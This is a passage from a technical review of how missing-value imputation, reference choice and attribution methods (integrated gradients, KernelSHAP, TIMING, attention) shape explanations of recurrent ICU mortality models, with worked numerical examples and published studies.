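$$\hat{x}_t^d = m_t^d\,x_t^d + (1-m_t^d)\big[\gamma_t^d\,x_{t'}^d + (1-\gamma_t^d)\,\bar{x}^d\big]$$

The network learns $w_d$ and $b_d$ separately for each variable. If $w_d$ is 0.1 per hour and $b_d$ is 0, the factor falls to 0.50 after seven hours. If the last measured lactate was 4.0 mmol/L and the average is 2.0, the network then receives 3.0. If $w_d$ is 0, the factor stays at 1 and the rule becomes forward filling, and if $w_d$ is very large, it becomes mean filling.

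GRU-D also shrinks its memory before each update:

$$h_{t-1} \leftarrow \gamma_{h,t} \odot h_{t-1}$$

Here the decay factors depend on the gaps in all variables together, so a long gap in potassium can weaken a memory that came from blood pressure. The indicators also have their own weights in the two gates and the candidate memory.

The learned factors are a kind of explanation, since they show how long the network keeps using an old result. On a second public collection of ICU records, the PhysioNet Challenge 2012, Che and colleagues found almost flat curves for most variables. The curves for a few variables, including temperature, breathing rate and the acidity of arterial blood, fell steeply, so the network relied less on their old values.

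#### Accuracy does not settle the choice

Che and colleagues compared four of these approaches on the same patients. The MIMIC-III data covered 19,714 admissions with 99 variables from the first 48 hours, and 1,716 of these patients later died in hospital. The PhysioNet data had 33 variables and 554 deaths. The figures are AUROCs averaged over five splits of the data.

| Network | MIMIC-III | PhysioNet |
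|---|---|---|
| GRU with mean filling | 0.819 | 0.820 |
| GRU with forward filling | 0.825 | 0.816 |
| GRU with mean filling, indicators and time since measurement | 0.838 | 0.816 |
| GRU-D | 0.853 | 0.842 |

GRU-D did best on both datasets, and *Probabilistic Imputation for Time-series Classification with Missing Data* (2023) still lists it among the common baselines, along with mean filling and added indicators. Simply adding the two extra grids helped on MIMIC-III but not on PhysioNet. Mean and forward filling differed by 0.006 or less, within the variation between splits. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez reached 0.874 with forward, backward and mean filling, on different patients and variables. Simple rules can therefore be good enough for prediction.

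The choice between forward filling and mean filling thus makes little difference to the AUROC, but it can determine whether a variable appears to matter in an explanation.

### One lactate result under five filling rules

In a model simple enough to check by hand, the logit is −3.0 plus 0.02 times the sum of the standardised lactate values for 48 hours, numbered 0 to 47. Lactate averages 2.0 mmol/L, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The patient has one lactate result, 4.0 at hour 6, which standardises to (4.0 − 2.0) / 1.6 = +1.25. In a linear model with the average as the reference input, each hour's attribution is its weight times its standardised value, so hour 6 receives 0.02 × 1.25 = +0.025 logits. The attributions of the other 47 hours depend on how the missing values are filled in.

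If the hours before the first result are filled with the average and later gaps are forward filled, hours 6 to 47 all hold +1.25. Lactate then receives an attribution of 42 × 0.025 = +1.05 logits, although only one of those 42 cells contains a measurement.

With mean filling, the 47 empty cells hold 0 and contribute nothing, so lactate receives +0.025.

Filling empty cells with a raw zero before standardisation gives each one a value of (0 − 2.0) / 1.6 = −1.25 and a contribution of −0.025. The one measured cell contributes 0.025 and the 47 empty cells contribute −0.025 each, so lactate's total is 0.025 − 47 × 0.025 = −1.15. Lactate therefore appears on the map as strong evidence of survival, even though the patient's only result was twice the average.

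| Filling rule | Standardised lactate in the 47 unmeasured hours | Attribution of lactate | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward | +1.25 throughout | +1.20 | 14.2% |
| Forward, average before hour 6 | 0 for 6 hours, then +1.25 | +1.05 | 12.5% |
| Decay with $w$ = 0.1, average before hour 6 | 0 for 6 hours, then falling from +1.13 towards 0 | +0.26 | 6.1% |
| Average | 0 throughout | +0.025 | 4.9% |
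| Raw zero before standardisation | −1.25 throughout | −1.15 | 1.6% |

Each attribution in the table is correct for the record the model received, so a better attribution method would give the same numbers. The disagreement comes entirely from the 47 filled-in cells.

The example holds the weights fixed to isolate the effect of filling. In practice researchers train a separate network for each rule, which would change the weights. With mean filling, for example, training might give each rare lactate measurement a much larger weight. With raw zeros, the network would probably learn that a lactate of exactly 0 means "not measured". Lipton and colleagues saw signs of this. They scaled each variable so that 0 was the bottom of its plausible range, yet an LSTM given zeros for missing values did slightly better than one given forward-filled values (0.813 against 0.806). They suggest that the LSTM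 had learned to recognise the zeros as missing values. Retraining can therefore shrink or reverse the differences in the table, but it may not eliminate them.

In a recurrent network, forward filling also distorts the timing in an explanation. In the earlier example, a single memory entry has an update gate that stays at 0.1. If lactate alone sets the candidate memory and the network receives the high value only at hour 6, about 1.3% of its effect is left at the end of hour 47. If forward filling repeats the value for 42 hours, the memory reaches 99% of the level it would eventually produce. Nearly half of that comes from hours 42 to 47, when nobody had measured lactate for a day and a half. A clinician who reads the map may conclude that the patient's lactate changed in the last six hours.

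Crabbé and van der Schaar, whose method picked out mostly late hours, also forward-filled laboratory tests, so some of the late cells that looked important may have been copies of much earlier results.

Tonekaboni and colleagues found that changing how values were filled in changed the explanation even though the network stayed the same. Their method, FIT, measures how much of a change in risk one variable explains when the other variables at that hour are unknown, so it has to fill in the others. They tried three ways of doing so on artificial data for which they knew which cells mattered, and scored how well the attributions separated those cells from the rest. A generator that had learned how the variables behave together scored an AUROC of 0.72. Carrying the previous value forward scored 0.53 and using the average scored 0.48, both about the same as guessing. Forward filling may work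 better on slow-moving laboratory values than on these artificial data, which shift abruptly.

### How filled values mislead a reader

The clearest published case comes from Chen and colleagues, who examined a dataset of pneumonia patients using an explainable boosting machine. This model adds up one curve per variable, so anyone can read each variable's exact contribution from its curve. The heart rate curve rose for very low and very high rates, as a doctor would expect. But between 38 and 125 beats a minute, which includes every normal rate, the model added 0.22 to the risk on a logarithmic scale.

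The dataset contained no normal heart rates, apparently because staff had recorded only abnormal ones. The 91% of patients with no recorded value were coded as 0, and the model gave them −0.04, the lowest contribution on the curve. It had no data between the low and high extremes, so it continued the elevated risk from either side across the gap. A patient with a recorded healthy rate of 80 would therefore get about 30% higher odds of death than the same patient with the entry left blank.

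Accuracy on held-out patients from the same hospital would not reveal this error, because none of them has a recorded rate of 80 either. The error would appear only when the model was used in a unit that records every heart rate. Earlier users of the dataset had not noticed it, but Chen and colleagues found it because their model let them see the whole curve. They corrected it by hand, lowering the curve between 38 and 125 to the level for the blank entries. They expect neural networks trained on the same data to make a similar mistake. A GRU has no such curve to inspect, and an attribution map for one patient shows the effect of at most one heart rate.

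Forward filling can copy a single typing error into hours of input. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez discarded impossible values, yet their summary of the data still lists a sodium of 1.21, more than 25 standard deviations below the average of 138 (standard deviation 5.4). Patients in their data had a sodium result in about four of the 48 hours, so forward filling would repeat the error for about 11 hours. The attributions for those hours would be large, and a reader could take their agreement as a sign that the finding was reliable.

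Mean filling causes a subtler error when researchers standardise the data after filling, as Tonekaboni and colleagues' account suggests they did. The added averages make the variable look less spread out than it is. If only 34% of the temperature cells hold measurements, the standard deviation falls from 0.86 °C to 0.50 °C. A temperature of 38.7 °C, which is 2.0 standard deviations above the average of the real measurements, then becomes +3.4. A retrained network can compensate with smaller weights, but a clinician who sees +3.4 beside the temperature will think the reading is rarer than it is. Researchers can avoid this by computing the average and standard deviation from the measured cells alone.

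Mean filling can also hide the influence of missing measurements on a prediction. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, two common attribution methods, both multiply by the difference between an input and its reference value. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez used DeepLIFT with the average as the reference, so every mean-filled cell had a difference of 0 and an attribution of exactly 0. A variable that nobody measured therefore looks the same on the map as one that staff measured every hour and always found average. Yet Lipton and colleagues suspect that recurrent networks can recognise constant filling and infer that the value is missing. If so, the network's output depends on the gaps but the map attributes nothing to them, and readers cannot detect this unfaithfulness from the map alone.

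More sophisticated imputation does not remove these difficulties. Some methods predict each missing value from the patient's other variables, for instance with a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Chen and colleagues warn that these methods can also cause problems in the final model, and that the problems are harder to spot because the imputation method is itself a black box. Imputation can make explanations misleading too. If a program estimates a missing lactate from blood pressure and heart rate, the importance the map assigns to lactate comes from those two readings, but the clinician will mistake it for a blood test that supports them.

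### Credit for the absence of a test

Missingness indicators make the effect of gaps visible, but they need careful handling. Lipton and colleagues show that adding an indicator to a linear model amounts to learning a single substitute value for missing measurements. If the lactate model uses mean filling and has an extra weight of −0.01 for every filled cell, dividing this by the lactate weight of 0.02 gives −0.5. The model therefore treats every missing lactate, for every patient and every hour, as half a standard deviation below average, or 1.2 mmol/L.

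A recurrent network can combine the fact that a measurement is missing with everything else in the record. Lipton and colleagues imagine two patients whose heart rates are missing, one because the patient went for a walk and the other because of an emergency. The attribution of a missingness indicator may therefore be positive for one patient and negative for the next, so a clinician can't learn a fixed meaning for it.

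In the linear example, for the patient with one lactate of 4.0, the measurement contributes +0.025 and the gaps contribute 47 × −0.01 = −0.47. Software that prints the sum in the lactate row shows −0.45. A clinician would take this as a reassuring lactate result, although the measurement slightly raised the predicted risk and the lack of further tests lowered it a good deal.

The attributions also depend on how the indicators are coded. If 1 marks measured cells instead of missing ones, a weight of +0.01 and a shift in the constant produce exactly the same predictions for every patient. But a reference input with all indicators set to 0 now represents a patient who had no lactate tests, and the indicators receive a total attribution of +0.01. When 1 marks missing cells, the same reference input represents a patient tested every hour, and the total is −0.47. Anyone who reports an attribution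 for an indicator therefore has to say which of these patients is the reference.

Lipton and colleagues give arguments for and against letting a mortality model use gaps in measurements. A model that learns from the habits of staff may fail once it changes those habits. If doctors order fewer tests for patients whom the model calls safe, the gaps no longer indicate the same risk as in the training data. Even without a model, a hospital that starts taking lactate from every patient every six hours would break the link between missing tests and risk. They also cite a pneumonia model that assigned lower risk to patients with asthma because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. On the other hand, doctors routinely infer their colleagues' worries from the tests in a chart, and such information is hard to remove from a powerful model.

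The second argument seems stronger for prediction, and the first for explanation. An indicator of which values are missing can improve the estimate, as it did for Che and colleagues on MIMIC-III. But a clinician who ordered three lactate tests and then sees a higher risk "because of lactate" needs to know whether the results or the orders raised it, since orders, like drug treatments, reflect the staff's judgement.

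### Computing a map that separates measurements from filling

Researchers can avoid most of the damage by keeping the indicator grid, even when the network does not use it. They can start by marking every cell of the map as measured or filled, for example by printing filled cells in a paler colour. For bilirubin, on average, about one of the 48 cells in a row would then be printed in full colour.

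The next step is to group each run of forward-filled cells with the measurement it came from. If variable *d* has results at hours $t_1, t_2, \ldots$, the credit for result *k* is the sum over the hours until the next result:

$$A_{d,k} = \sum_{t=t_k}^{t_{k+1}-1} a_{d,t}$$

For the patient in the example, the 42 cells become one line: lactate 4.0 mmol/L at hour 6, in use until hour 47, +1.05. The clinician can see at once that the whole contribution comes from one blood sample that is 41 hours old, and can repeat the test in case the result was wrong or the patient has since improved.

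Grouping has a drawback when patients differ in how often staff test them. If staff had measured the same patient's lactate every six hours from hour 6 and found 4.0 each time, forward filling would give the model the same record, and lactate would receive the same total of +1.05. But each of the seven results would receive only +0.15 and might drop out of a list of the ten most important findings. The sickest patients tend to have the most tests, so a list of single results would understate lactate's importance for them. Researchers should therefore report each variable's total beside the individual results.

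Mean-filled cells have no measured value to which their attributions could be added. They can still receive attribution when the reference is something other than the average, and it belongs on a separate line labelled "not measured". The attributions of indicators and of the time since the last measurement belong there too. Adding them to the row for the measured value would reproduce the −0.45 from the earlier example.

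The last step is to recompute the map under a second filling rule and compare the rankings. For example, the lactate model could include two more variables. Heart rate is measured every hour, is always +1.0, and has a weight of 0.015. Urea nitrogen has results of +1.0 at hours 6 and 30 and a weight of 0.02.

| Variable | Measured hours | Forward filling | Rank | Mean filling | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
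| Lactate | 1 | +1.05 | 1 | +0.025 | 3 |
| Urea nitrogen | 2 | +0.84 | 2 | +0.04 | 2 |
| Heart rate | 48 | +0.72 | 3 | +0.72 | 1 |

Changing the rule for filling in missing values reverses the ranking of measurements by attribution. Only heart rate keeps the same attribution, because it has no missing values. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, summarizes the comparison in one number.

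Researchers can test how the filling rule affects a trained GRU's explanations in two ways. They can refill the patient's record using another rule and run it through the same network, which is quick but gives the network records unlike those it was trained on. They can also train a second network on data filled by the other rule, which is a fairer comparison because the weights can adapt. However, two networks differ somewhat even when trained on identical data, so researchers also need a third network, trained on the original filling from a different random start. If the rankings differ no more between filling rules than between random starts, the filling rule is not the main source of doubt.

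If a variable keeps its sign and roughly its rank under both methods of filling in missing values, the clinician can rule out the choice of method as the cause of a false explanation, although the network may still be relying on the variable for a bad reason. If lactate moves from first place to last when the method changes, the map should show the measured value and its time, without the claim that lactate was the main reason for the predicted risk.

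## Assigning a risk score to its inputs

After the network is trained and the grid is filled, an attribution map still depends on the reference input with which the method compares the patient and on the rule that divides the difference in risk among the cells. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such disagreements to differences in the methods' assumptions, so a clinician using a map has to know which assumptions it rests on.

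### Choosing the patient to compare with

Dividing a predicted risk of 62% among the inputs requires a reference to compare it with. If the reference is the average patient, the attributions explain why this patient's risk differs from a typical one. If it is the same patient six hours earlier, they explain what has changed since then, and inputs that stayed the same, such as age, receive no attribution. A reference whose predicted risk is at the unit's alarm threshold would explain why the alarm went off. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes a comparison that included a reference of this kind, on the model's decision boundary, but concludes that no general rule for choosing a reference exists yet. The choice matters for tables of patient data as well as for images. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*,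 found that it can significantly change how well attributions identify the inputs that matter.

Many programs use a grid of zeros as the default reference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, suggests a reference whose predicted score is near zero, such as a black image for image networks. An intensive care record has no counterpart to a black image. Zeros describe a patient with a heart rate of zero if the values are not standardised, and an average patient, who still has some risk of death, if they are.

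The zeros that Bakumenko and colleagues used as the reference input for their LSTM describe a third patient. Each hour of their grid also includes missingness indicators and a separate column for each level of categorical variables such as the Glasgow Coma Scale. When every column is zero, the reference patient has an average heart rate that was never measured and is at none of the Glasgow Coma Scale's levels. Bakumenko and colleagues intended the zeros to represent the absence of measurements. Comparing a patient with that reference is reasonable, but it answers a different question from how the patient differs from an average one.

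With an average reference, measured values at or near zero also almost disappear from the map, as mean-filled cells do (*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, 2020). In a severe asthma attack, for example, patients breathe fast and their carbon dioxide falls, so a normal level is a warning that they are tiring. A network could learn this, but the map would still give the normal value an attribution of zero. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) adds that inputs far from a constant reference may receive too much credit, and suggests shifting every input by the same amount instead. This removes the bias, but it also removes the information about how unusual each value is, which clinicians usually want.

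Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, studied a similar problem in medical images. In pressure recordings from the oesophagus, disease can show up as missing pressure waves. An all-zero reference then matches the diseased region, which receives almost no attribution. They proposed that a reference should contain little evidence of the disease, look like a possible patient and stay close to the patient being examined. To meet these conditions, they generated a healthy version of each image. On three datasets, this reference gave more faithful and more clinically relevant attributions than zeros, blurring or random noise.

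An intensive care version would be the patient's own record without the signs of deterioration. Building one requires a generator that has learned which values of lactate, blood pressure and the other variables occur together. Any cell that the generator leaves unchanged receives an attribution of exactly zero in the map, even if the network relies on that cell.

Researchers can also use real patients as references, computing one map for each and averaging the maps. This method, called expected gradients, avoids using a reference patient who could not exist. Geiger and colleagues included a version with 50 randomly drawn training images in their comparison. Comparing a patient with everyone in the unit explains why the patient's risk differs from the usual one, while comparing only with survivors explains why it is higher than theirs.

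### Integrated gradients

The simplest way to score an input is by its gradient, which is how fast the risk changes when that input changes slightly. Gradients mislead when the risk is already close to 100%. Suppose a model has two standardised inputs:

$$\text{logit} = -2 + 1.0 \times \text{lactate} + 0.5 \times \text{respiratory rate}$$

If lactate adds 6 to a patient's logit, respiratory rate adds 2 and the remaining terms sum to −3, the logit is 5 and the predicted risk of death is 99.3%. Raising lactate further would add less than one percentage point to the risk, so the gradient of the risk with respect to lactate is almost zero, although lactate accounts for most of the risk.

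Integrated gradients avoids this by following a straight line from the reference $x'$ to the patient $x$. It computes the gradient at each point on the line, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the patient's value and the reference value:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

*F* is the network's output, here the risk, and α is the fraction of the way from the reference to the patient. A less extreme patient might have a lactate of +2 and a respiratory rate of +1, compared with 0 for both in an average reference. Between the reference and this patient, the logit rises from −2 to 0.5 and the risk from 0.12 to 0.62.

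| α | Logit | Risk | Gradient for lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| 0.25 | −1.38 | 0.20 | 0.161 |
| 0.50 | −0.75 | 0.32 | 0.218 |
| 0.75 | −0.13 | 0.47 | 0.249 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.235 |

The gradient for lactate averages 0.201 over the whole line, so lactate receives 2 × 0.201 = 0.40. The gradient for respiratory rate is always half as large, so respiratory rate receives 1 × 0.101 = 0.10. The two attributions sum to 0.50, the difference between the patient's risk and the reference risk. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls this property completeness.

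Completeness also lets researchers check the error from approximating the integral with a finite number of steps. Bakumenko and colleagues used 20. With 20 steps that include the end point, the attributions in the two-input model sum to 0.51 instead of 0.50. The error could be much larger for a recurrent network whose gates open and close abruptly, so researchers should report it.

Bakumenko and colleagues' LSTM includes a masking layer, which normally skips any hour in which every input is zero. The network would therefore skip all 48 hours at the all-zero reference but process them all just beyond it, so the predicted risk could jump. Integrated gradients misses such jumps, so the attributions would not sum to the difference from the stated reference, which this check could catch.

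If the reference is instead the same patient's record from six hours earlier, when lactate was +1.5 and respiratory rate was already +1, the reference risk is 0.50 and there is only 0.12 to divide. Lactate receives all of it because respiratory rate has not changed. The table adds two more references. For the raw zeros, we assume that lactate has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.6, and that respiratory rate has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5.

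| Reference | Lactate, respiratory rate | Reference risk | Attribution of lactate | Attribution of respiratory rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average patient | 0, 0 | 0.12 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Zeros before standardisation | −1.25, −4 | 0.005 | +0.35 | +0.27 |
| Two real patients, averaged | 0, 0 and 1, 3 | 0.12 and 0.62 | +0.32 | −0.07 |
| Same patient six hours earlier | 1.5, 1 | 0.50 | +0.12 | 0 |

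The patient's risk is 0.62 in every row. A reference of zeros before standardisation describes someone who has stopped breathing, but the model gives it the lowest risk in the table because it has learned that slower breathing is safer. Respiratory rate therefore receives nearly three times as much attribution as it does with the average reference. With the two real patients as references, the attribution to respiratory rate is negative, even though the patient breathes faster than average, because one of the two breathes even faster.

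Most points on the line also describe records unlike any in the network's training data. Halfway to an average reference, for example, a man's sex is coded as a value between male and female, and a test that staff ordered is coded as only partly ordered. The network still returns a risk for such a record, but it was not trained to return a sensible one.

### Shapley values and their approximations

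Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together. Shapley values introduce them one at a time, record how much the risk changes when each arrives, and average the changes over every possible order. For input *i* among *n* inputs:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

*N* is the set of all inputs, *S* is a set of inputs that have arrived, and *v(S)* is the risk when only those inputs are known. In the two-input model with the average reference, the risk is 0.12 with neither input known, 0.50 with only lactate, 0.18 with only respiratory rate, and 0.62 with both. Lactate adds 0.38 if it arrives first and 0.44 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.41. Respiratory rate adds 0.06 if it arrives first and 0.12 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 0.09.

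Integrated gradients gave 0.40 and 0.10. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that integrated gradients applies the Aumann–Shapley method, which economists developed for sharing costs.

#### Correlated inputs

The formula requires a risk for a patient when only some inputs are known, so the unknown inputs need substitute values. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two main ways to choose them. The marginal version takes the unknown inputs from the reference, regardless of the known inputs. The conditional version averages over the values that patients with those known inputs tend to have. The two versions agree only if the inputs are independent, which they rarely are in intensive care.

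Consider again the model that uses urea nitrogen but not creatinine. Suppose its logit is −2 plus the standardised urea nitrogen, both standardised values are +2 in this patient, and their correlation is 0.8. The marginal version gives urea nitrogen +2.0 on the logit scale and creatinine 0. In the conditional version, the expected urea nitrogen given only a creatinine of +2 is about +1.6. Creatinine therefore receives +0.8 and urea nitrogen +1.2, although the model ignores creatinine.

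The marginal version describes the model correctly here, but only by giving the network impossible patients. If it keeps a patient's systolic pressure of 70 and takes an average mean pressure of 80 from the reference, the mean pressure is higher than the systolic. Similarly, replacing lactate at hour 20 with the average, while hours 19 and 21 still hold 4.0 mmol/L, creates a one-hour dip that no laboratory would report. The network's response to such records affects the attributions, although nobody will ever use the network on them. The conditional version avoids impossible patients but requires a good statistical model of all the inputs together, which is hard to build for a full intensive care record.

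Sarpong and Commey stress that attributions of either kind are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and the data rarely meet.

#### Cost on a 48-by-32 grid

A grid of 48 hours and 32 variables has 1,536 cells, and the number of possible subsets has 463 digits, so nobody can compute exact Shapley values for it by brute force. KernelSHAP estimates them from a sample. It keeps a random subset of cells, replaces the rest with reference values, runs the network and repeats. It then fits a weighted linear regression to the resulting risks:

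$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big[f\big(h_x(z)\big) - \phi_0 - \sum_j \phi_j z_j\Big]^2$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if the trial keeps cell *j* and 0 if the trial replaces it, and $h_x(z)$ is the resulting record. The weight $\pi(z)$ is largest for trials that keep almost every cell or almost none. The coefficients $\phi_j$ estimate the Shapley values.

The usual number of trials is twice the number of cells plus 2,048, or 5,120 for this grid. The regression has only about three trials for each unknown, so a second run with different random subsets may give noticeably different numbers. If the reference is a sample of 100 real patients instead of one average record, each trial takes 100 runs of the network, or 512,000 runs for all the trials. Treating each variable's 48 hours as a single input cuts this to 32 unknowns and 2,112 trials, but the map no longer shows when a variable mattered. Integrated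 gradients needs about 20 runs forward and back through the network. Bakumenko and colleagues chose it for their LSTM partly because Shapley methods take a lot of computation for long sequences.

GradientSHAP combines the two approaches. It draws a reference from a set of real records, picks a random point on the line between that reference and the patient, and multiplies the gradient there by the difference between the two:

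$$\phi_i \approx \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\Big[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\Big]$$

Each draw requires one gradient computation. The average approximates the marginal Shapley values if the network is close to linear between the references and the patient, even when the inputs are correlated. It approximates the conditional values only if the inputs are also independent. A GRU is not linear, because its gates multiply inputs by one another, so the result is better understood as integrated gradients averaged over several references. With few draws, the attributions sum only approximately to the difference in risk.

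Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez used DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Shapley values. DeepLIFT takes the difference between the network's output for the patient and its output for a reference input, and passes that difference back through the network layer by layer.

### TIMING

Jang and colleagues identify two problems with using integrated gradients with a zero reference on patient records. The intermediate records may be unlike anything in the training data. All the hours also shrink together, so every intermediate record keeps the same pattern over time. If a falling blood pressure affects the prediction because lactate was rising at the same time, the gradients at these records never show how the network responds to one without the other.

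Their method, TIMING, keeps random stretches of the record at their true values while the rest moves from zero to the patient's values. At each step along the line, the program picks 50 segments. Each covers one variable for between 10 and 48 consecutive hours. It computes the gradients, discards those for the cells that it held fixed, and finally averages each cell's gradients over the steps at which the cell was free to move. In the formula, *M* is a grid with 1 for cells that move and 0 for cells that stay, and ⊙ multiplies cell by cell:

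$$\text{TIMING}_{t,d}(x) = \mathbb{E}_M\left[x_{t,d}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\alpha (M \odot x) + (1-M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha \;\middle|\; M_{t,d}=1\right]$$

The segments always fit inside the 48 hours, so they cover the middle of the stay more often than its ends. Under the published algorithm, a cell in the middle remains fixed in about 73% of the steps, and one in the first or last hour in about 16%. Attributions for the middle of the stay are therefore computed from fewer gradients and should be noisier.

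Jang and colleagues prove that the attributions need not sum to the change in risk. The two-input model illustrates why. Suppose that, when TIMING scores one input, it holds the other fixed half the time. With respiratory rate moving, lactate receives 0.40 as before. With respiratory rate fixed at +1, the risk rises from 0.18 to 0.62 and lactate receives the whole 0.44, so its average is 0.42. Respiratory rate receives 0.10 with lactate moving and 0.12 with lactate fixed, an average of 0.11. The two averages sum to 0.53, but the risk rose by 0.50.

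Jang and colleagues accept this loss to see how each cell matters in several contexts. The scores can still rank the cells, but a clinician can't read 0.42 as lactate's share of the 50-point rise. Researchers also can't check their arithmetic by confirming that the scores add up to that rise.

Jang and colleagues explain whichever class the network predicts, so the meaning of an attribution's sign depends on the prediction. For most patients the network predicts survival, and a positive attribution means that the cell pushed the prediction towards survival. For a patient whom the network expects to die, it means that the cell pushed the prediction towards death. Because there are only two outcomes, the program can reverse the signs for predicted survivors so that a positive attribution always means a higher risk of death.

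### A recurrent model of death in critically ill children

*Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network's Predictions of ICU Mortality Risk* (Ho, Aczon and colleagues, 2019) is the most detailed application of these ideas to a recurrent mortality model. It used 9,855 stays by 7,358 patients at Children's Hospital Los Angeles between 2009 and 2017. About 4% of the stays ended in death. The network had three LSTM layers and took 398 inputs an hour, including drugs and procedures but not diagnoses. Ho and colleagues kept all of a patient's stays in the same part of the data, so no test patient appeared in the training data. Twelve hours after admission, the network's AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.86 for PIM2 and 0.88 for PRISM3-12, two established scores.

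Their main idea was to change what zero means. The first column of their grid compares the child with the average patient in the unit, and every later column holds only the change since the previous hour. A forward-filled cell becomes zero because no new value was recorded, so setting a cell to zero means "no recorded change". This is a much more natural reference than an average lactate in the middle of septic shock.

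They then explained the network in two ways. The first, the learned binary mask, searches for the smallest set of cells that brings the predicted risk to zero at every hour when the program sets them to zero:

$$M^* = \arg\min_{M}\; f(x \odot M) + \lambda\,\lVert 1 - M \rVert_1$$

Each entry of *M* is 1 if the cell stays and 0 if the program deletes it, and the second term penalises deletions. Ho and colleagues required a yes-or-no mask because half a chest X-ray has no clinical meaning. Gradient methods cannot search over yes-or-no choices directly, so the program first finds a mask with values between 0 and 1 and then picks cut-offs, working backwards through time. It stops when the risk is below 5% at every hour or after three rounds. Since 4% of the stays ended in death, "zero risk" in practice means close to the average child's risk. The mask marks only evidence for death, so it cannot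 show that a change was reassuring.

The second method was KernelSHAP, with every unknown input replaced by "no change". It divides the risk at each hour among that hour's changes. In the paper's example, the risk is 0.45 and would have been 0.15 without new measurements. A fall in heart rate adds 0.25, a rise in systolic pressure subtracts 0.15 and an unchanged dose of epinephrine adds 0.20. The 0.15 includes the effect of any information the network has stored from earlier hours, so the map explains only each hour's update to the risk.

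Ho and colleagues examined two children who died, chosen because each child's predicted risk rose only once, over about 15 hours. One was an infant whose whooping cough had caused pneumonia and acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The leading inputs for this child included exhaled carbon dioxide, blood oxygen, breathing rate and blood gases. The other was a three-year-old with continuous seizures caused by bleeding in the skull, and pressure inside the skull ranked third among the inputs. These results fit the diagnoses, which the network never received. But the rise in risk drew on 177 of the 398 inputs in the first child and 188 in the second, so any short list leaves out most of the inputs that received credit.

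For two children who survived, the leading inputs were mostly general signs of severe illness. In a 16-year-old with a curved spine, both methods identified lactate, which had risen from 9.2 to 24.5 mg/dL (about 1.0 to 2.7 mmol/L).

Ho and colleagues also compared groups of patients. Among 122 stays for sepsis, 13 of the 15 inputs that mattered more than in other patients matched clinical expectations, and five of them were antibiotics. They acknowledge that this may only reflect that doctors give antibiotics to patients with sepsis. For 112 stays with brain tumours, only 5 of 11 such inputs matched expectations.

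Across all 2,008 stays in the test data, the two methods shared 39 of their top 50 inputs. Chance alone would give about six. The lists differed mainly in drugs and laboratory tests:

| Type of input | KernelSHAP's top 50 | Binary mask's top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 30 | 32 |
| Laboratory tests | 5 | 12 |
| Procedures and equipment | 4 | 2 |
| Drugs | 10 | 4 |
| Demographics | 1 | 0 |

Ho and colleagues attribute the two methods' disagreement about drugs to unchanged doses, which can receive a score from KernelSHAP but not from the binary mask. However, their version of KernelSHAP replaces unknown inputs with zero, and an unchanged dose is already represented as zero. The replacement changes nothing, so the true Shapley value of an unchanged dose is zero. The scores they found for these doses probably come from sampling error or from their changes to the software, so part of the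 disagreement may be noise.

The agreement on 39 out of 50 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Vital signs change almost every hour and laboratory results only when staff repeat a test, so both methods have far more opportunities to credit a vital sign. Ho and colleagues judged the results only by their clinical plausibility. They also did not examine whether a second run or a retrained network would give the same maps, although a slight change in one value can flip a cell of the binary mask from 0 to 1.

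KernelSHAP took a median of 0.95 minutes per patient and the binary mask 4.6 minutes, while the predictions took about a tenth of a second. Either method is fast enough for a network that updates its risk score once an hour.

### Attention weights as explanations

Some networks produce numbers that look like attributions as part of making the prediction. An attention layer assigns each hour or visit a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and passes the weighted sum to the output. The weights need no extra computation, and a reader can easily take a weight of 0.6 to mean that the visit accounted for 60% of the risk.

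RETAIN, which Choi and colleagues introduced in 2016, was designed to make this reading more defensible. One recurrent network reads the visits in reverse order and produces a weight $\alpha_t$ for each visit. A second produces a list of weights $\beta_t$, one for each entry of the visit's vector $v_t$. The logit is then a weighted sum of the visit vectors:

$$\text{logit} = w \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\beta_t \odot v_t) + b$$

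Each visit vector is a sum over that visit's inputs, so RETAIN can split the logit exactly into one signed contribution for each input. The split treats the attention weights α and β as fixed. If lactate had been lower, the two recurrent networks would also have produced different weights, and lactate's contribution doesn't include that effect. Ho and colleagues similarly object that attention explains only part of the network.

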